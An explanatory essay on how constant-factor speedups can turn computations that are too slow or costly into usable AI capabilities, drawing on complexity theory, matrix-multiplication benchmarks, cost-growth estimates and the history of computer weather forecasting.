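# When a Constant-Factor Speedup Turns an Impractical Computation into a Usable AI Capability

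## What makes a possible computation unusable?

A computer can, in principle, carry out any calculation that can be written as a finite procedure. In practice, people run only the calculations that finish soon enough, cost little enough and fit in the machine's memory. These limits matter a great deal in artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems do enormous amounts of arithmetic. A tenfold speedup saves money on a job that people already run. If a job was previously ten times too expensive to run, the speedup arguably gives an AI system a new ability.

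Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. People in the field count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Training builds a model from data by running examples through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model, as happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question. A developer pays for training up front and for inference on every request. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, so matrix multiplication is a good example of how much speed matters.

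A possible computation is unusable when it exceeds a budget, which is the most time, money or memory that someone can or will spend on it. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer recalls a company whose recommendation algorithm gave great suggestions but took about a second to run. A rewrite in C, a language that runs close to the hardware, cut that to under 10 milliseconds, and the page no longer seemed slow to users. A money budget works the same way. A shop owner might pay a cent per message for software that sorts her customers' emails, but not a dollar, because an assistant does the work for less. Memory is the working space where a machine holds its numbers. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture to students at MIT, recalls that the Apple II home computer of 1977 had 48 kilobytes of it, and that many early programs would not fit without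 intense reworking. One photo from a modern phone is dozens of times larger than the Apple II's memory.

### Why theorists drop the constants

Theorists who study how hard problems are mostly ignore these budgets. They ask how the cost of a method grows as the problem grows.

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes roughly 2n³ operations, because each of the n² entries in the product needs n multiplications and about as many additions. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by eight. The 2 in 2n³ is a constant factor. Theorists leave it out and write that the method grows as n³, because when n is large enough, the method with the slower growth rate needs fewer operations whatever the constants are. For example, a method that takes 100n² operations needs more operations than one that takes n³ when n is below 100. At n = 10,000 it needs a hundredth as many, and the gap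 widens as n grows.

A constant-factor speedup matters even less when the number of steps grows exponentially. If a problem with n items takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second needs about 40,000 years for 100 items. A machine a thousand times faster needs about 40 years, but adding ten more items brings the time back to about 40,000 years.

Specialists in matrix multiplication go further and count only the multiplications, because only those determine the exponent. The computer scientist Chris Umans says in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) that the additions "sort of disappear".

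The linear speedup theorem also supports the habit of ignoring constant factors. It applies to Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on long tapes, one square at a time. *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) sorted computations into classes by the number of steps, T(n), that such a machine needs to print the first n digits of its output. It proved that T(n) and k times T(n) define the same class for any positive constant k that a machine can compute. So if one Turing machine does a job in T(n) steps, another can do it in half as many, and another in a thousandth as many.

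The proof constructs a second machine in which each tape square holds two of the first machine's symbols and the control unit has enough memory to keep track of the symbols around the reading head. The second machine can then access everything that could affect the first machine's next two steps, so it performs both in one. Repeating the construction halves the time again, but each repetition requires a larger alphabet and a more complex control unit. Packing ten binary digits into one square, for example, takes an alphabet of 1,024 symbols and a control unit that can handle all of them. Hartmanis and Stearns count steps but not the size of the alphabet, so their measure shows the speedup without the added machinery. They also point out that their classes do not depend on how fast the machine's components are. Chip designers do something similar when they widen a processor to handle more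 bits per step, but they have to pay for the extra hardware.

In some other models of a computer, a constant-factor difference in time does change which problems a program can solve. *Constant time factors do matter* (Jones, 1993) uses a simple programming language as its model, and Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) recount this result for it in an article that works out the explicit constants. In another article, they count the result as a merit of the approach because it brings the theory closer to practice.

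Theorists call a problem feasible if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. One advantage of this definition is that it doesn't depend on the choice of machine. Hartmanis and Stearns show, for instance, that a one-tape machine can do in about T² steps what a machine with many tapes does in T, and the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. But "feasible" in this sense is only loosely tied to what anyone can run. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis as saying that for any polynomial algorithm on offer he would rather run some exponential one. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps to process ten items, while an exponential algorithm that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps can process 100,000 items in about 22,000 steps.

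### Algorithms that nobody runs

Ignoring constant factors lets theorists predict how a program will behave without running it. It also leads them to algorithms that are the best known on paper but that nobody has used. *Galactic Algorithms* (Lipton, 2010) gave these their name, which Lipton credits to fellow theorist Ken Regan.

One of his examples comes from Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's work on graphs, which are networks of points and links. Their theorem guarantees a polynomial-time test for membership in each of a very broad range of graph families, but the constants in those tests are enormous. David Johnson, an authority on hard problems, once remarked that for any graph that fits into the known universe, one would rather have an algorithm that takes n⁷⁰ steps, where n is the number of points, than a constant-time algorithm with one of Robertson and Seymour's constants. For a ten-point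 graph, the algorithm Johnson preferred would take 10⁷⁰ steps.

An algorithm can be galactic because of its exponent rather than its constant. Lipton's examples include one of his own algorithms, which finds approximate equilibria in games. Its exponent is huge and grows with the size of the game, so no plausible constant-factor speedup would make it practical.

Lipton's most disputed example is Strassen's method. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this repeatedly to blocks of larger n-by-n matrices reduces the growth in work from n³ to about n^2.81. Michael Mitzenmacher, a computer scientist who sets the method as homework, objected under the post that his students' programs beat the schoolbook method once the matrices have a few dozen rows. Another reader replied that the schoolbook method suits modern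 chips far better, because its memory accesses are regular and the chip can do many of its multiplications at once. If that gives it a tenfold advantage, this reader calculated, Strassen's method catches up only at about 155,000 rows. At the usual eight bytes per number, a single matrix of that size takes up about 190 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of the server in Leiserson's lecture.

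The two can both be right because the first compares Strassen's method with plain code and the second compares it with highly tuned code. Programmers have mostly chosen the tuned schoolbook method. According to Communications of the ACM, most software for multiplying dense matrices (those without many zeros to skip) does not use Strassen's method.

Lipton thinks galactic algorithms can still be valuable, because their techniques can turn up later in usable algorithms, and computers can change until the algorithm itself becomes practical. Low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in transmitted data, became practical in this second way. Robert Gallager devised them for his doctorate at MIT in 1960, but engineers largely ignored them because decoding required too much computation for the hardware of the day. Researchers rediscovered the codes in 1996, and they are now widely used.

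### One multiplication, ten programs

Constant factors can be very large even when the mathematics stays the same. In a lecture, Leiserson compares programs that multiply two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on a rented Amazon server with 18 processor cores. Every program in the table uses the schoolbook method, which takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, about 137 billion.

| Program | Running time (seconds) | Total speedup over plain Python | Share of the server's peak speed |
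|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 21,041.67 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,155.77 | 18 | 0.014% |
| C, loops reordered | 177.68 | 118 | 0.093% |
| + compiler optimisation | 54.63 | 385 | 0.301% |
| + all 18 cores | 3.04 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| + tiling | 1.79 | 11,772 | 9.2% |
| + divide and conquer | 1.30 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| + vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
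| + vector instructions, written by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

Plain Python is slow because an interpreter reads and decodes each statement every time it runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. The reordering step only changes the order of three nested loops. In the original order, the program jumps 4,096 places through memory for each new number from the second matrix. In the new order, it reads neighbouring numbers, which the chip fetches in batches, so the same sums take about a sixth of the time. Tiling and divide and conquer split the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the cache, the fast memory next to the processor. Vector instructions handle several numbers at once.

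From the first version to the last, the running time falls from almost six hours to 0.39 seconds, a factor of 53,292. Using cores that the Python program left idle accounts for a factor of about 18, and the remaining factor of about 3,000 comes from how the code moves data and issues instructions. Intel's professionally written library took 0.41 seconds on the same task. *There's plenty of room at the Top*, published in *Science* in 2020 by Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues, includes a version of the exercise. PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law* reports their figures as seven hours in Python and 0.41 seconds after tuning, or about 60,000 times faster.

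These numbers are extreme, and Leiserson warns his students not to expect gains of this size elsewhere. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), which reran a similar comparison, cautions that Python is completely unsuited to the problem and that the results will be "very exaggerated". The factor also varies with matrix size. The programmer of the recommendation algorithm tried matrices of 1,000 rows and found a speedup of a little over 3,000 times, from 130 to 140 seconds with plain Python loops to 40 milliseconds with a standard library. That test used a different machine, but a smaller gap is expected because small matrices put less strain on the cache. The table is evidence of how big a constant factor can be, but not of how much faster AI developers could make their code, since they already use tuned libraries.

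In more ordinary software, constant-factor slowdowns build up gradually. Programmers often solve a new problem by converting it into one that existing code already solves, and each conversion wastes a little computation. If a program stacks twenty conversions, each 80% as efficient as a custom solution, it ends up about 100 times less efficient than it could be, according to *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, MIT CSAIL's news story about the *Science* article.

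### The argument and the reply

Gwern illustrates the gap between possible and actual with an ant that, given galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, might perhaps come to understand human civilisation. No such ant has ever existed or will. Gwern uses the ant to argue against the idea that people must be able to think whatever an AI can think because both are computers of the same general kind, but the example applies equally well to AI systems. A system's capability in principle is what it would do with unlimited time, money and memory, and its usable capability is what it does within a stated budget. The feasibility threshold is the point at which the resources a computation needs fall to its budget.

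With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Everyone who runs a computation has a budget for it, in time, money and memory.
2. An AI system has a usable capability only if the computation behind that capability fits the budget.
3. For some capabilities, the computation is already known and exceeds the budget by no more than a fixed factor, say ten.
4. A constant-factor speedup of that size brings the cost down to the budget and leaves the result of the computation unchanged.
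5. Therefore a constant-factor speedup can take an AI system from lacking a usable capability to having it.

Premise 2 is close to a definition, but we need evidence to know how often Premise 3 holds.

One objection is that a speedup changes only the price of a capability, since anyone willing to spend ten times as much could already have had it by using the slower method. Hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow anyway, so on this view a faster method can at most make the capability available sooner.

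## How can a fixed speedup produce a sudden gain?

How much sooner a speedup makes a computation affordable depends on how far over budget the computation was and how fast prices and budgets were already changing. A small model includes both factors.

If a task costs C with today's method, a method that is s times faster cuts the cost to C/s. Someone with a budget of B will run the task only if C/s is at most B, which means the cost-to-budget ratio, C/B, is at most s.

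The shop owner would pay up to a cent to have software sort a customer's email. If today's software costs 3.2 cents per message, her ratio is 3.2. A method three times as fast lowers the cost to about 1.07 cents, so she keeps paying her assistant. A method four times as fast lowers it to 0.8 cents, so she switches. A method ten times as fast lowers it to 0.32 cents, which saves her more money but doesn't sort the messages any better. Plotted against the speedup s, the share of her email that the software sorts jumps from none to all at s = 3.2.

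Steps like this make it easy to misjudge an improvement. The shop owner saw no change when the speed tripled but a large one when it rose slightly further, from three to four times the original, even though tripling it was probably harder to engineer. The condition is equivalent to C ≤ s × B, so a budget ten times larger has the same effect as a method ten times faster. The objection therefore holds for a single task with a flexible money budget. But the shop owner has no reason to raise her budget while the assistant is the better deal.

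### Many tasks at once

An AI system can serve many tasks, each with its own cost and budget, so what matters is the share of tasks whose ratio is at most s. Costs and budgets range over many powers of ten, which makes it natural to work with the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose that log₁₀(C/B) follows a bell curve with median log₁₀ m and standard deviation σ. The share of tasks within budget is then

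share(s) = Φ((log₁₀ s − log₁₀ m) / σ),

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If the median task needs √10 (about 3.2) times its budget and s is 10, the share of tasks that fit within budget rises from Φ(−0.5/σ) before the speedup to Φ(0.5/σ) after it, where 0.5 is the base-10 logarithm of √10.

If σ is 2, the share of feasible tasks rises from 40% to 60%. About two-thirds of tasks have ratios between 0.03 and 316, so many were already feasible and many remain infeasible. The speedup adds only the fifth of tasks whose ratios lie between 1 and 10. If σ is 0.2, the share rises from 0.6% to 99.4%. About two-thirds of tasks then have ratios between 2 and 5, and the speedup makes nearly all tasks feasible at once. Someone who saw only the results might call the second gain a breakthrough and the first routine, although the same tenfold speedup produced both.

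At its steepest, the curve climbs by about 0.4/σ for each factor of ten in speed. When σ is 0.2, a speedup of only 1.26 times is enough to take the share from 40% to 60%, provided that it straddles the median. It also matters where the median lies:

| Median cost-to-budget ratio | σ | Share affordable now | After a 10-fold speedup | After a 100-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2 | 40% | 60% | 77% |
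| 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.6% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 32 | 2 | 23% | 40% | 60% |
| 32 | 0.2 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

In the bottom row, one tenfold speedup has almost no effect, but a second makes nearly every task feasible.

So the suddenness of the gain depends on how closely the ratios for real tasks cluster. Ratios cluster when tasks need the same amount of computation and have the same limit on it. On the recommendation page described earlier, requests took about a second each and visitors presumably had similar patience. Ratios also cluster when many tasks depend on one computation, as when a single training run, once practical, yields a model that can do thousands of things. They spread out when the tasks have little in common. Correcting a typo and rewriting a bank's payment system are both programming, but the amounts of computation they need differ by many powers of ten.

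Some scientists think that many of their own problems are just beyond the reach of today's computers. *Simulations* (2012), a discussion of the pitfalls of scientific computing, describes many such problems as "tantalisingly close". This is only an impression, and it may be biased because scientists are likely to pay most attention to problems just out of reach.

### Scores that rise smoothly

Many abilities have no single threshold. On many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, the average score rises gradually with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold speedup raises it by the same amount.

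Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech use a curve of this kind in *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run language models on benchmarks. They convert the fraction of correct answers, Y, into its logit, ln(Y/(1−Y)), and treat the logit as linear in the logarithm of cost. The score itself then follows an S-curve, because the same increase in the logit adds fewer percentage points near 0% and 100% than in the middle. Earlier studies had found this shape for training compute, and Gundlach and colleagues infer that it also holds for inference.

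The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the slope from a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. In his reading, a hundred times more inference compute raised the score on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, from around 20% to around 80%. A tenfold increase covers half of that distance on the logit scale, so a method that needs a tenth of the compute would raise the score from 20% to 50%, or from 50% to 80%, without using more compute in total. The curve for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, is only about half as steep. A hundred times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score from around 33% to around 66%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, warns in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) against relying on these slopes, because the chart has few points and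 no numbers on its compute axis.

A smooth average can consist of many small steps. Suppose that a model fails each AIME question below some compute threshold and succeeds above it, and that the threshold varies by question. A climb from 20% to 80% over a factor of 100 then implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 in the base-10 logarithm of the thresholds. This is much closer to the wide case in the example above than to the tight one, and a tenfold speedup centred on the midpoint of the climb would raise the score from one third to two thirds. In practice, a model often gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others, which blurs the steps further.

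Users can still experience a smooth gain as a sudden one when a job needs many steps in a row to go right. Suppose an AI agent, a system that works through a job on its own, gets each step right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent and nothing catches them, it completes a 20-step job correctly 12% of the time. Now suppose that ten times more inference per step improves the agent along the AIME curve, which multiplies its odds of success on each step by four. It then gets each step right 97% of the time and completes the whole job correctly 58% of the time.

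A limited budget also holds scores back more on some tests than on others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the measured progress with rising inference prices. Among the most cost-efficient models, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year with the cost of a run held fixed. On AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, scores grew at similar rates whatever the budget. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scores on those two tests may have gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model.

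### When only part of the job speeds up

So far the speedup has applied to the whole cost. More often, a new method speeds up one part of a job and leaves the rest alone. If that part accounts for a fraction p of the original cost and becomes k times faster, the speedup for the whole job is

s = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Some of the work in such a machine is housekeeping that has to run one step after another. Amdahl concluded that this overhead alone would "place an upper limit on throughput", in a passage reproduced in *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017).

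Suppose an AI agent takes 100 minutes to fix a bug. The model spends 80 minutes writing code, and the computer spends 20 minutes running tests. If the model becomes ten times faster, the job takes 8 + 20 = 28 minutes, which is only 3.6 times as fast. If the model becomes ten times faster again, the job takes 20.8 minutes, which is only 1.35 times as fast as before. The tests take 20 minutes however fast the model is, so the job can never run more than five times as fast as it did at the start.

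A 3.6-fold gain is just enough for a task that needs 3.2 times its budget. If the model's share of the work had been 60 minutes instead of 80, the job would have taken 46 minutes, a 2.2-fold gain, and the task would still be over budget. When one part becomes ten times faster, it must have made up at least about 76% of the original running time for this task to fit its budget.

Matrix multiplication has almost no sequential part, but products built on it have many other costs, some of which aren't computation. If a lawyer spends $50 worth of time checking a draft that costs $5 to generate, a model ten times cheaper lowers the total from $55 to $50.50.

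### How long the slower method would have taken

Suppose that the compute a buyer can afford multiplies by g every year. After t years the budget covers gᵗ times as much work, so the old method becomes affordable to everyone the speedup would have helped today once gᵗ = s. Solving for t gives

years gained = log(s) / log(g),

with both logarithms in the same base. For a tenfold speedup this comes to 1.4 years if g is 5 and 0.6 years, or about seven months, if g is 50. A hundredfold speedup gains only twice as many years as a tenfold one.

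In its article on the cost of inference, Epoch AI imagines an AI that can perfectly replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, but at first only for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the price is $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A customer with $500 to spend faces a starting price 100 times her budget and waits two years. A tenfold speedup on the first day would lower that starting price to $5,000 and shorten her wait to one year.

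The formula also gives how quickly tasks become feasible in the many-task model without any special speedup. At g = 5, the feasible share of a tightly bunched set of tasks (σ = 0.2) rises from 20% to 80% in about six months, while a widely spread set (σ = 2) takes almost five years. So a gain can look sudden partly because the tasks are tightly bunched, even before anyone invents a faster method.

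*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, works out a version of this calculation to find when a scientist with a long computation should wait and buy a faster computer later. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a form of Moore's law. If a calculation would take N months on today's machine, waiting w months and then running it takes w + N × 2^(−w/18) months. For any calculation shorter than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, it is best to start at once. For a longer one, the best wait is about 26 × ln(N/26) months, after which the run takes about 26 months. For example, a 41.2-month calculation finishes about three months earlier if the scientist waits a year before buying the computer and starting.

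Including the best wait, the job takes 26 × (1 + ln(N/26)) months in total. Dividing N by s saves 26 × ln(s) months, which again equals log(s)/log(g). Under the paper's assumption, a tenfold speedup therefore saves about 60 months. The saving is that large only if the job, started immediately, would still take at least 26 months after the speedup. A tenfold speedup makes a ten-month job finish only nine months sooner, because the best choice was already to start it immediately.

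### Which growth rate to use

Published values of g range from under 2 to several hundred, mainly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). For AI models more broadly, it reports growth by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010 and attributes most of that to higher spending.

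Spending explains most of the recent growth too. According to Epoch AI, training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips grows only 1.49-fold. Together, these increase training compute about 5.2-fold a year. A developer who relies on this trend to make up for a method that is ten times slower is therefore planning to spend about six times as much 1.4 years from now. A developer whose spending stays flat gets only the 1.49-fold gain and would wait 5.8 years, slightly longer than the astronomers' five.

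The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but the growth rate of capacity depends on the unit. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Individual budgets can grow much faster. The same collection includes an estimate that the coding-agent usage of OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. A budget growing at that pace increases tenfold in a little over three months, though that pace is unlikely to last.

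Inference prices have fallen faster than chips have improved because developers also find ways to get the same score from smaller, cheaper models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis tracked the price per token (the word fragment that language models read and write) of the cheapest model that matched a given benchmark score. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 beat it on GPQA-Diamond at 12 cents per million. Across benchmarks and score levels, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50.

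Gundlach and colleagues find a much slower fall, of 5 to 10 times a year. They multiply each model's price by the number of tokens it uses. This matters because reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out of its analysis, write long chains of working before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues also include many more models per benchmark. Another of their explanations is that earlier analyses covered a period of unusually rapid change before April 2024. This is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, in which the median rate of decline rises to 200 times a year once data from before January 2024 is removed.

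Epoch AI has since acknowledged that its earlier figure isn't ideal evidence, because it ignores reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to models that have trained on the test questions. Its estimate was "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year in early 2026 and 13 times by September.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate. It compares the list prices of hundreds of models at equal measured capability and finds that prices per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), so g is only about 1.7. Its index covers the whole market, including models that are poor value, whereas the other estimates follow the cheapest model that does the job. A buyer who switches to the best offer every few months will see prices fall at closer to the faster rates. Zhu's data do not establish that the price of a completed task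 fell, but they cover too few models to test the 13-fold figure.

| What the rate measures | g per year | Years gained by a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 5.8 |
| Average token price at equal capability (Zhu) | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Frontier training compute (Epoch AI) | 5 | 1.4 |
| Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
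| Cost of AI use, September 2026 estimate (Epoch AI) | 13 | 0.9 |
| Token price at a fixed score, earlier median (Epoch AI) | 50 | 0.6 |

The objection is that cheaper hardware and bigger budgets would have made the old method practical anyway, and its strength depends on which rate is used. Inference-price rates are wrong for testing this because they already include gains from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut prices about threefold a year. Dividing by such a rate converts a new speedup into months of ordinary progress, including other people's speedups. Someone who keeps the old method and a fixed budget gains only at the chip rate, and waits nearly six years.

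These rates describe abilities that some model already has. The cost of running the record-holding model rises by 3 to 18 times a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because small gains at the top take much more inference. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times more inference, the best available performance costs ten times more. As a result, new tasks keep becoming possible at costs well over budget, while older ones gradually become affordable.

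Prices also don't fall as steadily as the formula assumes. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, because new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini offered more capability at similar prices. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, so a task that was 3.2 times over budget at typical market prices in January would have been about as far over in July.

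## What changes when an answer must arrive by a deadline?

Some answers are still useful to a buyer who waits a year for cheaper software, but others lose their value sooner. A forecast of Tuesday's weather is useless if it arrives on Wednesday, however accurate it is. In such cases the computation must finish before the event, and the time available doesn't grow from year to year as spending does.

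Weather forecasting is a well-documented example. Whether a forecast arrives in time depends on the ratio of its computing time to how far ahead it looks. At a ratio of 1, a 24-hour forecast takes 24 hours to compute, so it arrives at the same time as the weather it predicts. In practice the ratio has to be well below 1, because forecasters need time to gather observations and the public needs time to act on the forecast.

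### A six-hour forecast by hand

In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, which explained how to calculate the weather from the laws of physics. His method divides the atmosphere into cells and describes the air in each with seven numbers, including its pressure, temperature and wind. Equations give the rate at which each number is changing. These rates are used to calculate the numbers a few hours later, and the process repeats from there. Today's forecasting models work essentially the same way.

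Richardson tried the method while serving with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War. Starting from observations made at 7 a.m. on 20 May 1910, he calculated how pressure and wind would change over the next six hours at two points in central Europe. He calculated more slowly than the weather changed, so his "prediction" was of events long past, according to American Scientist.

Richardson estimated that 32 people, each ten times as fast as he had been, could do the job in three hours. *Richardson's Forecast-factory* (Lynch, 1993) uses this estimate to calculate that Richardson alone would have needed 960 hours, or 40 days without sleep. Peter Lynch, a meteorologist who has written much of this history, thinks he more likely worked about ten hours a week for two years. Lynch doubts that Richardson meant six ordinary weeks when he wrote that the work took "the best part of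 six weeks". Many accounts still give the time as six weeks, including *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* from NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans. Even if the work took only 960 hours, Richardson calculated 160 times more slowly than the weather changed, and he covered only two points.

Richardson imagined meeting the forecast deadline with human computers. *An artist's impression of Richardson's fantastic forecast factory* (Lynch, 2016) reproduces his description of a hall like a theatre, where each person works on one part of the map and a man in the centre shines a blue light on regions that fall behind. Richardson put the staff at 64,000. Lynch's earlier article corrects this to 204,800 for the whole globe, and that many people could only keep pace with the weather. To run five times faster than the weather, which Lynch takes as a practical target, the hall would need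 over a million people.

The forecast was also badly wrong. Richardson calculated that the pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal air pressure, but the barometer hardly moved. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, reran the method on a computer with Richardson's data and got the same figure. When he smoothed the data beforehand to balance the winds and pressures, the calculated change was less than 1 hectopascal. Richardson's unbalanced data had set off fast ripples called gravity waves in the calculation, which swamped the slow changes that make up the weather.

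Computing faster would therefore have given Richardson the same wrong answer sooner, but with enough speed he could have used the method differently. Lynch points out in *Richardson's Forecast* that a long series of very small time steps would have given noisy results with a reasonable average. Richardson could not have done that much arithmetic.

Lynch's *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction* lists three obstacles besides arithmetic. Mathematicians didn't yet understand why some calculation schemes became unstable, meteorologists didn't fully understand the balance between wind and pressure, and observations from high altitude came too late. The instruments went up on balloons, and someone had to find them afterwards and analyse the recordings. This took days or weeks, so even a million people in a hall would have had little up-to-date data to work on.

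### A day's weather in a day

By the late 1940s, several of these obstacles were gone. Balloons now sent their readings back by radio, and electronic computers existed. The mathematician John von Neumann set up a meteorology project in Princeton and recruited Jule Charney to lead it.

The group first planned to solve nearly the full equations of the atmosphere, but gravity waves again made this impractical. Such a calculation becomes unstable if its time step is longer than the fastest wave takes to cross a grid cell. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) explains that the short steps this required would have taken more computation than the available machines could do. Charney derived simpler equations without gravity waves, which allowed longer steps. Gravity waves travel at roughly the speed of sound, which would have limited steps on the group's coarse grid to about half an hour. With the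 simpler equations, three-hour steps were stable, which cut the number of steps about sixfold.

That was still not enough for a model with several layers of air. *Richardson's Dream* (Lynch, 2005) lists a layered version as the group's plan B, which was too demanding, and a single-layer version as plan C. Few meteorologists expected a single layer to give useful forecasts. So the group met its time budget partly by computing something simpler, which changed the answer.

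In March 1950 five meteorologists began using ENIAC, an early electronic computer that the US Army had built to calculate the paths of shells. Working day and night for 33 days, they produced four 24-hour weather forecasts on a grid of 19 by 16 points. ENIAC could hold only about ten numbers in its working memory, so the team had to punch intermediate results onto cards, about 100,000 of them in the month.

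Each forecast took about 24 hours when ENIAC didn't break down, but it typically broke down every few hours. NOAA says that breakdowns made the first forecast take longer than 24 hours. The 24 hours included sorting and handling cards away from the machine, so speeding up the electronics by some factor would have sped up the whole forecast by less than that factor. Like Richardson's, these forecasts were for weather that had already happened, in four cases from January and February 1949.

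The forecasts had some skill, but not much. Lynch recreated them with modern data and compared them with a forecast that tomorrow's weather map will look like today's. The computer's typical error was clearly smaller in one case, clearly larger in another and about the same in the other two. Its score for the slopes in the pressure pattern, which largely determine the winds, was clearly better in three cases and about equal in the fourth.

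Lynch quotes Charney as telling the US National Academy of Sciences that the 24 hours needed to compute the forecast had mattered little because this was "purely a technological problem". Two years later, Charney's group made the same prediction on its own computer in five minutes.

| Machine | Time for a 24-hour forecast | Speed relative to the weather |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1950 | about 24 hours | 1 |
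| Princeton group's own computer, about 1952 | 5 minutes | 288 |
| IBM 5110 desktop, late 1970s | about an hour | about 24 |
| Sony laptop, about 2007 | 0.03 seconds (main loop only) | about 3 million |
| Nokia 6300 phone, 2008 | under a second | over 86,000 |

This is an unusually clear case of a constant-factor speedup, because the forecast stayed the same while the time to compute it fell. ENIAC had already produced every number in the forecast, but only the faster machine could have produced them the evening before. Lynch's practical target of five times the speed of the weather lies between the first two rows. Speed beyond that adds almost nothing to this particular forecast, since a map computed in 0.03 seconds is no more useful for planning tomorrow than one computed in five minutes.

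The slow version was still valuable as research because it showed Charney's team that even a single-layer model gave recognisable weather. That result led other groups to start work within two years.

### Forecasts on a schedule

The Swedish air force's weather service was the first to issue routine real-time forecasts by computer. From December 1954 it forecast the weather over the North Atlantic three times a week, according to History of Information's *The Royal Swedish Air Force Weather Service Computes the First Routine Real-Time*. It used a single-layer model and a Swedish computer called BESK, which was briefly the fastest in the world.

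In the United States, the Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy founded a joint forecasting unit in July 1954. It installed an IBM 701 in March 1955 and began regular forecasts in May. The unit used the computer to run a more ambitious model with three layers, and NOAA's *Our History* calls the first results "very disappointing". By mid-1955 the unit was producing forecasts twice a day, but they were much worse than those that experienced forecasters drew by hand. The layered models were consistently worse than the simple one, so the unit went back to a single layer. According to NOAA, the forecasts showed useful and steadily increasing skill from 1958.

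It therefore took about three years to get from forecasts that arrived on time to forecasts that people had a reason to use. Meeting the deadline was necessary, but the unit's model still had errors that more speed could not fix. Running it daily helped to fix them, because the forecasters could compare every forecast with the weather that followed. They could not have done this nearly as quickly with a model that took 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast.

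Once forecasts were useful, faster computers improved them gradually, mainly by letting forecasters calculate more before the same deadline. According to NOAA, finer grids and more detailed physics use up each new machine's capacity at once. Computing twice as many points in each horizontal direction, with time steps half as long, takes about eight times the work, so a tenfold speedup makes the grid only about twice as fine. Lynch (2007) reports that the useful range of forecasts has grown by about a day per decade, while computers became about ten billion times faster in five decades. That is roughly half a day of range for each tenfold speedup, and some of that gain came from satellites and better methods.

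### Many forecasts by the same deadline

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting data grow quickly, and after some days a single forecast is of little use. Forecasters get around this partly by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 10 of 50 forecasts show a storm in Dublin, the chance of a storm there is about 20%. A single forecast can't give that probability at any resolution.

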